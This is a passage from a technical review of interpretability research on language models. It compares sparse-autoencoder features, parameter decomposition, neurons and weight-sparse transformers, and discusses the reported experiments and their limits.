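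A language model described 100 learned features from each autoencoder. It then received texts with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marked tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher than the random one.

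A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it passes on structure already in the text. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties, such as which token is present, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions, but the same few properties are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers are not linear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks also preserved such structure, and perhaps added to it.

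The description scores therefore don't show whether a feature reflects anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues say this doesn't imply that trained networks have only trivial features. They also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy stayed low across layers in the random networks but rose with depth in the trained networks, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. The control's features also had high entropy but were almost impossible to describe, so the combination of high entropy and good descriptions, rather than high entropy alone, sets the trained networks apart.

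The natural response is to include random networks in the tests. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 with their shuffled model, whose features scored no better than chance on the output test. Heap and colleagues also mention a chess experiment where autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. So the problem is with a popular score, and better tests can avoid it.

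### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted how the autoencoder could train. The experiments mainly used Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 elements. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder's directions. If the usual measures detect meaningful features, a fully trained autoencoder should score much better on them than these restricted versions.

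| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, the restricted versions are less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value r can be 0.8r + 0.6t, where training can set t to any direction perpendicular to r. Its similarity to t is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. And if only the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each element should be active, which is what the description score measures. The last row is harder to dismiss, because successful interventions are among the best evidence that learned features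 are real.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of elements active on every input, found 99.9 per cent.

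With a more realistic mixture of common and rare features, TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the other designs found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. TopK's success in the first case shows that the task was possible, so the failures were due to the other designs. These percentages may not carry over to real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can rebuild its data fairly well from the wrong directions.

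### The same data with a different seed

If a dictionary uncovers the network's own units, training it again should produce much the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 elements each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair the elements one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

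Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, on average about 35 per cent of each one's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features are easy to describe. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest match the algorithm could assign it had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Each training run therefore misses some features that a person would find interesting.

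The overlap falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training. It is also higher for autoencoders with a plain ReLU and a sparsity penalty, as in the work of Bricken and colleagues, than for the newer TopK design. This helps to explain why *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reported that its training was robust to a change of seed.

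Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues partly defend learned features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and searched for each feature of one autoencoder in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. Their matching criterion was looser than Paulo and Belrose's, since several features could match the same one and only the decoder directions had to agree.

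The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less. They were active less often, so for a fair comparison the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature. Even then, removing the stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned a substring (part of a word) 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the stable ones.

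The unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. The triangle of three features in two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose one run learns the triangle's three directions, and another learns the same triangle turned by 60 degrees. Each direction then has a similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest counterparts, so the matching test finds no shared features. Yet both dictionaries describe the same plane, and either can rebuild any point in it from at most two elements. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, there is no more reason to attribute one set of directions to the network than the other. The network represents something in such a region, but the seed determines which directions the dictionary uses to describe it.

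Researchers can make dictionaries more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and trained briefly from that starting point, with almost no loss of accuracy. Others tie the directions to examples in the data, or order the elements so that the first ones reconstruct as much as possible. Stability rules out accidents of the random seed, but every run is trained to favour sparsity, so a feature created by the sparsity objective could still reappear every time.

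### Dictionaries of different sizes

Feature splitting had already shown that a dictionary's contents change with its size. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller units).

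One test of completeness, using dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small, was to add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If the error rises, the feature duplicates something the smaller dictionary already represented. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely, as well as representing others more coarsely.

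Large dictionaries fail in a different way, by learning combinations of the network's features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six elements can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine elements can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the network has six features.

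Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a large, real dictionary by training a second autoencoder on its 49,152 directions. This autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 elements. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into elements including science, famous people, Germany and astronomy. Given only the descriptions of a feature's elements, a language model picked the right feature out of five in 73 per cent of cases.

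However, these parts explain only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The rest of the Einstein direction may contain what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The experiment shows that the feature has recognisable parts, but not that these parts make up all of it.

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose likewise regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space. This is sensible, since different dictionaries can both be accurate, just as a map of counties and a map of parishes can. But it means giving up one of the original hopes for dictionary learning, which was to list all of a model's features and so check, for example, that it will never lie. A dictionary whose contents depend on its seed and size can show that a model represents something, but a feature missing from the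 dictionary may still be in the model.

### The part that no feature explains

Even a very large dictionary rebuilds activations imperfectly. The table shows some of the autoencoders that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small. The last column shows recovered loss, measured the same way Bricken and colleagues measured it.

| Elements in the dictionary | Mean squared error | Loss recovered (%) |
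|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 97.5 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0 |

Making the dictionary 128 times larger removed 58 per cent of the squared error. The first doubling reduced it by 18 per cent and the last by only 6 per cent.

A recovery of 98 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against setting the activations to zero, which badly damages the model. Reconstructions can also be judged by how much training a model needs to reach the same loss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million elements made it perform like a model with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. Small improvements in loss take a lot of training, and many of the abilities that people want to explain may depend on them.

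Defenders can reply that the missing part consists of features too rare for the dictionary to include. The extra features in larger dictionaries support this, as do Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, where the autoencoders mostly missed rare features. Rare features are probably not the only cause, since imprecise directions and strengths also leave an error. Nobody can interpret the missing part, which is a problem in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request for malware, this unexplained part kept them from tracing the refusal.

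### Simple baselines for steering and detection

If a network really uses a feature, that feature should be useful for controlling and monitoring the network. In 2025, Wu and colleagues compared autoencoders with simpler methods on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts in them. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar comparison that year. In both studies, the simpler methods matched or beat the autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues cite both results as reasons to doubt that autoencoders find meaningful features.

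A typical simple method subtracts one average from another. Suppose a layer's average activations are (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference, (2, 0), is a direction for harmfulness. A researcher can measure the component of new activations along it to detect harmful requests, or add it to the activations to steer the model. A dictionary might instead have one feature for weapons, another for drugs and a third for fraud, so a detector that used only one of them would miss most harmful requests. (The example is invented.)

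The comparison is unequal because the simple method needs labelled examples, so someone must already know which concept to look for. A dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody had thought of. Marks and colleagues, for instance, needed no balanced data to remove gender from their classifier.

If a dictionary's features lose to a baseline, that is also weak evidence about what the network contains. A direction fitted to a particular task can beat the network's real units at that task, especially if the task combines several of them. The 2025 results are a good reason not to use a dictionary when labelled examples are available, but they don't settle whether its features are real.

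### General rules and lists of cases

The best evidence for learned features comes from interventions on trained models, such as the experiments with the Golden Gate Bridge feature and the capital of Texas. Such results show that later layers respond to the features' directions as the descriptions predict, but not whether those directions are the units the network computes with.

Suppose a network adds two digits by a general rule. A transcoder trained to imitate it could have 100 units, one for each pair of digits, with the unit for 3 and 4 promoting "7". On single digits it would reproduce the network's output exactly, with one active unit at a time and a perfect description for each. Intervening to switch on the unit for 3 and 4 would also produce "7". But the network has no such units, and they can't predict what it will do with 12 + 5. A sparsity penalty would still favour them over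 a smaller dictionary with ten units for the first digit and ten for the second, because the smaller dictionary would need two active units at once.

Something like this may have happened in Goodfire's study of GPT-2 Small, where one transcoder feature had an effect only for the starting year 11. Other cases are difficult to judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. This could be an entry in a table that the network learned, or one that the transcoder introduced.

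Some knowledge is a list of separate cases. No rule gives the birthdays of celebrities, so a network that can output them correctly must have stored them case by case. A list can also be useful where a rule exists. If the network treats all the inputs within each case alike, a researcher can check its behaviour with one example per case. But it is risky to use the list to predict what happens on inputs outside it.

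### Components of the weights

A third answer is to look for the units in the weights, which do the computing, and not in the activations, which are its results. This is parameter decomposition. The version by Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose lead researchers work at Goodfire, writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term, or subcomponent, reads one direction v from the incoming activations x and writes one direction u, so it contributes u multiplied by v·x. Δ is the part of W that the subcomponents miss, so the sum is exactly W. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents from different matrices can be grouped into larger components, but the researchers found most subcomponents readable without grouping.

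There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method adds a condition about how the network uses the parts. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is on each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies every subcomponent by a factor m:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … , with each m anywhere between its g and 1

A fully important subcomponent must be left unchanged, while a wholly unimportant one can be kept, removed or scaled down. Δ always counts as unimportant. The model's output should remain nearly the same for every permitted choice of factors. Training can't check every choice, so it uses random ones together with ones that a search has found to be especially damaging. Other terms in the loss keep the total importance low and break up subcomponents that are important too often. The researchers added the term that breaks up subcomponents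 partly because some seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when v·x was positive and another when it was negative, much like the two poles of a gated neuron.

A decomposition must give the right output whichever unimportant components are left on. This requirement is meant to exclude decompositions that just have a separate component for each input. Take a network with a single weight of 2 and two possible inputs, 1 and 3. A false decomposition has one component of 2 for the input 1, another component of 2 for the input 3, and a component of −2 that is never important. They add up to the true weight, and each input gets the right output when only its own component is on. But if the component for 3 stays on when the input is 1, the output is 4 instead of 2. The decomposition therefore fails the test, while a single component of 2 passes. Autoencoder training has no such test, because it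 never turns inactive elements back on.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token. In further runs, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 while the number available grew eightfold. The transcoders trained for comparison used more features whenever more were available. The method's clearest advantage over dictionaries is that the size of the decomposition no longer determines what it contains.

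The method also works on attention, which the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold fixed. For instance, the model's tendency to attend to the previous token depends mainly on one pair of subcomponents whose weights span several attention heads.

Another example shows how much a small circuit can leave out. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing two subcomponents lowers this to 0.046. A circuit of 14 subcomponents predicts ">" correctly when all the others are off, but fails completely once a search can turn some of them back on. For the shorter text "< u", a circuit the researchers selected to withstand such changes has 162 subcomponents. Circuits that others have tested only by ablating everything outside them may also be too small.

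If the subcomponents are real parts of the mechanism, editing one should have a predictable effect. The researchers got the model to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o", by changing what a single subcomponent writes, although they call the example cherry-picked. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit close to the emoticon but more in the rest of the text. As with autoencoders, the interpretable method was most competitive when labelled data were scarce.

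The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model has a loss of 2.71. When the unimportant subcomponents are multiplied by random factors, the loss is 2.84, which the original model had already reached after 27 per cent of its training. With only the important subcomponents active, the loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. This compares well with the 10 per cent for GPT-4, especially as that figure comes from replacing only one layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

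The main condition also holds only in part. After 20 steps of searching for damaging factors, the model's predictions had a divergence of 0.83 from the original ones (0 means identical). After 320 steps the divergence was 40, and the output was completely different. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a search for damaging factors can combine many tiny interferences that never matter in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough. Until that is known, it is hard to say how far the decomposition excludes lists of cases.

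The method also doesn't remove the need to understand neurons. In an MLP layer, the subcomponents of the first weight matrix feed into the neurons, each neuron applies its function f, and the subcomponents of the second matrix take the results as input. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which subcomponents influence which, but have only begun to study how they combine inside the neurons.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, demonstrate a related method on Qwen3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. They decompose weights and activations together, tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes, partly because a decomposition of the weights alone isn't unique. They used the method to recover the mechanisms behind a known circuit, which completes sentences like "Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. But the activation features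 are learned too, so the doubts about seeds and dictionary sizes could apply here as well.

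## Neurons and learned features compared on the same tasks

Researchers also disagree about whether neurons or learned features explain a given behaviour with fewer units. They can test this by ranking the units of each type by attribution and counting how many of the top-ranked units it takes to reach a given faithfulness.

On subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed far fewer learned features than what they counted as neurons to recover a small model's performance. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B and closed the gap by taking neurons from a different point in the MLP layer and using a better method to estimate each neuron's contribution.

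### Hidden units instead of outputs

Earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the layer's hidden units, which are neurons in the strict sense.

Suppose one hidden neuron carries the information that the subject is plural. It writes a vector with 4,096 entries, so the information appears in the output as small changes to many coordinates. A circuit of hidden neurons needs one node for this information, while a circuit of output coordinates may need hundreds. Unlike the output coordinates, the hidden neurons are also a privileged basis.

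In the experiments, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. A few hidden neurons had very high attribution scores and accounted for a large share of the total effect. The output coordinates with the highest scores were concentrated in the last two layers, so a circuit made of them would also show little about the earlier steps.

### Relevance patching

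After this change, the neurons still did somewhat worse than the learned features. The rest of the gap came from integrated gradients, which averages a gradient over several steps between two values of a unit. This method needs a separate backward pass for each step and can be inaccurate in deep models. A poor estimate ranks the wrong neurons highest, and the circuit then needs extra nodes to make up for them.

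Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues developed it at the same time as Arora and colleagues, who were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. It still multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats three quantities as constants, fixed at the values they have on the input in question:

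- the factor by which each block rescales the residual stream before reading it
- the attention pattern
- the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), by which SiLU multiplies z

The copy gives the same output as the original on that input, but it responds to changes in a much simpler way.

Gated neurons need one more rule, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. The neuron from earlier has g·x = 2 and u·x = 3. With the SiLU factor fixed at 0.88, its activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. Multiplying each quantity by its gradient gives 5.3 for both g·x and u·x, so together they receive credit for twice the actual activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such product, and each quantity gets about 2.6. Without this "half rule", the credit would double at each gated layer, so a path through five of them would get 32 times too much. Neurons whose influence passes through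 many later layers would then rank too high.

RelP cannot detect a neuron's effect on where the model attends, because the copy holds the attention pattern fixed. But the researchers used the copy only to choose the nodes. They tested the resulting circuits on the original model, where leaving out important nodes would lower faithfulness.

RelP's advantage may also be limited to small units. On a separate benchmark, where the nodes are whole MLP layers and attention heads, its average score tied with a simpler gradient method's.

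### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

The main test used the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues. The researchers used 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to rank the nodes and 40 others to test the circuits. The learned features came from Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders whose dictionaries have eight times as many elements as the activations have dimensions.

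About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb on its own, and ablating it removed almost all of that preference. Circuits of learned features were about the same size. RelP, the better method, mostly helped the neurons. It improved the results slightly for features from the MLP outputs and not at all for features from the residual stream.

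Two hundred neurons are fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because the researchers counted a neuron separately for each token. For example, in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 of layer 19 matters at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

The findings were similar for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where neurons remained competitive with features and larger dictionaries didn't give noticeably smaller circuits. Neurons also did well when the researchers ranked them without the paired sentences, by comparing each activation with zero. This matters because the behaviours people most want to explain rarely come with paired sentences.

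The researchers needed far more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. A list of 200 neurons therefore shows well which neurons matter, but it is still far from explaining how they work together.

### The capital of Texas in neurons

Arora and colleagues also wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and traced the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses to answer them. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same kind of question in Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoder features.

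For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the attribution threshold. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues had found in a different model.

The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' labels. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named another state's capital. The highest-ranked neuron in the "say a capital" group was the one whose scaling switched most answers from the capital to the state.

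This is good evidence that the model computes the state before the capital and that neurons represent this intermediate step. It is a little weaker than the evidence from the transcoder study, because these experiments only rescaled neurons that were already active, whereas Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the Texas features with California ones and got the answer "Sacramento".

The neurons' labels also fit their group names only loosely. The Dallas group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron for words ending in "un". The groups were useful for steering, but a person would not recognise any of the 23 neurons as the Dallas neuron.

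The researchers repeated the exercise for addition, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For every possible last digit, they found a neuron whose attribution score largely separated sums ending in that digit from the others. Given one sum that ended in the digit and one that didn't, the score was enough to identify which was which at least 90 per cent of the time. Other neurons tracked the tens digit or whether the sum was odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons like these, and the new work showed that these neurons belong to the circuit that produces the answer.

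### What the comparison holds equal

The comparison used the same model, sentences, attribution methods and ablation procedure for neurons and features. Some of the remaining differences favour the features. For example, as in the earlier study by Marks and colleagues, a circuit of features could include error nodes, which a circuit of neurons doesn't need.

Using neurons also requires no extra training. The Llama Scope dictionaries already existed, but a new model would need dictionaries trained for every layer, and perhaps again for each saved copy to follow the model through training. RelP runs on the model without loading any dictionaries into memory.

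However, the number of nodes is a poor measure of how easy a circuit is to understand. Arora and colleagues listed the neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", along with their automatic descriptions. The description of the negative pole of neuron 12056 in layer 19 begins "direct references to objects or concepts", but the researchers found that this pole responds to plural subjects in English. Another neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its description includes "qualities or categories". Someone relying on the descriptions would not learn that these neurons track whether the noun is plural, which is what the task tests. The researchers also removed 12 neurons from their circuits for the capitals task by hand because those neurons were active whatever the question.

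The study didn't measure whether the features were easier to describe than the neurons in circuits of the same size. It also left transcoders out of the agreement test, although many researchers now prefer them for tracing circuits. Ameisen and colleagues had compared transcoder features with neurons and found the features better, but they first set weak activations to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that this differs from keeping all the neurons and ranking them by attribution. A weakly active neuron can still have a large effect on the output.

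### Learned features and factual knowledge

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about which unit is better. They studied how Gemma 2 2B and 9B recall facts, such as that the official language of Ingushetia is Russian, using ParaRel, a standard set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Their learned features came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of sparse autoencoders for these models.

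They measured a unit's effect by the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer:

drop = (probability before ablation − probability after) / probability before

The interpretability score measures how easy a unit is to describe. GPT-4o mini is given the three facts that activate the unit most and predicts the unit's activation on six others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

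In another experiment, researchers trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase those facts by setting some of the MLP weights to zero.

| Measure | Learned features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Drop after ablating all selected units | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Drop after ablating one unit | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Interpretability score | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Erased facts the model can no longer give | 0.8 | 0.65 |
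| The same, with the question rephrased | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated facts the model still gets right | 0.7 | 0.2 |

All figures are approximate. The first three for neurons are calculated from the ratios that Chen and colleagues report. The features in the table come from the residual stream after each MLP layer.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether units respond only to the relevant facts. They chose the units associated with five relations, such as a person's employer, and varied the share of inputs that concerned those relations from 0 to 100 per cent. The features' average activation rose steadily with the share. The neurons were clearly active even at 0 per cent, and their activation changed much less.

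Only one of the two problems Arora and colleagues identified applies here. Chen and colleagues looked at the right neurons, the hidden units of the MLP layers, but they chose among them with integrated gradients, and a better method might have found neurons with larger effects.

Their way of ablating features is a more serious problem. They encoded the activation, set the chosen features to zero, decoded the result and replaced the original activation with it. The measured effect of the features therefore includes the autoencoder's errors. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8. Decoding with all the features in place lowers this to 0.6, and removing one feature lowers it further to 0.45. The formula gives a relative drop of 0.44, but removing the feature accounts for a relative drop of only 0.25 from 0.6. Marks and colleagues had avoided this by adding the error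 back.

One of the study's baselines suggests that the distortion could be large. The researchers also used reconstruction to ablate components found by independent component analysis, an older statistical method. Ablating these components caused a drop of about 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B, which is also more than ablating the neurons caused.

Other differences favoured the features. A direction in the residual stream can carry what several earlier layers have written, while a neuron carries only its own contribution. The researchers chose features that were strongly active on the relevant facts, so it isn't surprising that their activation followed the share of such facts. In the erasure test, they removed all of a neuron's output weights, but used the features to choose individual weights to remove. The feature-based edit was more selective, which may explain why the models kept more of their other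 knowledge.

The interpretability scores don't depend on these ablations, and they agree with the earlier tests by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. I think these scores are the most convincing part of the study, although six predictions per unit is a small test and a better description might have raised the neurons' scores.

The results on effects are also compatible with those on subject-verb agreement, because the size of each unit's effect is a different measurement from the number of units that are enough for a task. If 200 neurons share a task equally, removing any one of them has little effect, but the 200 together may still form a small and faithful circuit. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many units are enough to recall a fact. One could measure this by ranking neurons and features on ParaRel with RelP, keeping the autoencoder's error in place, and comparing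 the faithfulness of the resulting circuits.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model so that its neurons are better units, rather than look for better units in an ordinary model. Bricken and colleagues had tried limiting how many neurons could be active at once, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they set all but the largest weights to zero at each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to just a few places.

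They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, they trained an on-off switch for each node to keep the model accurate with as few nodes as possible. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

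One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues can explain all of them:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation for any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
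3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and the model uses two if the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.02 in 100, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. It does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. At least in this case, understanding a sparse model also revealed something about dense ones.

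Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model improves both, but *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains unsolved. The main hope it describes is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3.

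The 16-fold difference is in the number of connections, so it doesn't show that neurons in ordinary models are 16 times worse as units. In a dense model, almost every possible connection exists. A circuit with 20 neurons in one layer and 20 nodes that read from them in the next has about 400 connections, while a circuit of the same size in a sparse model might have only 25. A 16-fold difference could therefore arise without any difference in the number of neurons. The results for Llama fit this. About 200 neurons were enough when the researchers kept all the connections between them, but they needed about 100,000 connections when they selected connections individually among the top 1,000 neurons.

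The difference in connections still affects how easily people can read a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of the non-zero weights one at a time in sparse models, but not in dense models such as Pythia-70M. Ordinary training seems to produce neurons that form reasonably compact circuits, but not weights that make sense individually.

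Gao and colleagues found that some nodes still had several functions after sparse training, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful to a model. Wider models might solve the problem, since theirs have thousands of neurons per layer while dictionaries can have millions of elements.

To connect sparse and dense models more directly, researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers, so it's too early to tell whether bridges could be used to explain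 a model the size of Llama.

Their trained switches produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did, at every level of accuracy. Arora and colleagues and Marks and colleagues all chose their nodes by attribution, so their circuits may be larger than necessary, and by different amounts for neurons and for features. A better method has already changed the relative sizes of neuron and feature circuits once, and they could change again.

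## How much of a language model can be read neuron by neuron

A few hundred neurons can account for how a model chooses between "is" and "are", but that choice is a tiny part of what a language model does, and the neurons that make it may be unusually easy to interpret. Tigges and colleagues studied the neurons of a whole model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Goodfire published the paper on its own website on 10 November 2026.

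The model is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It is a mixture of experts that activates 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks*. Such a model splits an MLP layer into many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts have a total of 4,096 neurons in each layer. A shared expert also processes every token.

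Tigges and colleagues list three ways neurons could have turned out to be unusable. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only clusters or directions make sense. A neuron might take extreme values on inputs too varied for any short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

### Removing the weak activations

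The first test measures how many neurons the model needs at any one moment. On each token, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts, about 7.8 per cent, and set the rest to zero. In symbols, the experts' contribution h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … becomes

m₁h₁d₁ + m₂h₂d₂ + …

where m is 1 for the activations they kept and 0 for the others. They left the shared expert alone. The selection starts afresh on every token, so a neuron that drops out on one token can return on the next.

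The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2, for example, would become 2.058, and the typical probability the model gives to the correct token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. That is a small increase for discarding more than nine-tenths of the activations, although a small difference in loss can represent a lot of training, as it did in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

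An average can also hide damage to particular abilities. Part of the paper is about restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those where both factors of a gated neuron are below zero. These activations tend to be weak, because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. A neuron with g·x = −1 and u·x = −3 has an activation of about 0.8, compared with 5.3 for values of 2 and 3. A rule that keeps the strongest activations will usually discard the weaker one, even if the model's output depends on it.

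Tigges and colleagues also found that a neuron has most of its effect on later parts of the model when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. For a neuron with activations on 1,000 tokens, these are the 30 highest and 30 lowest values.

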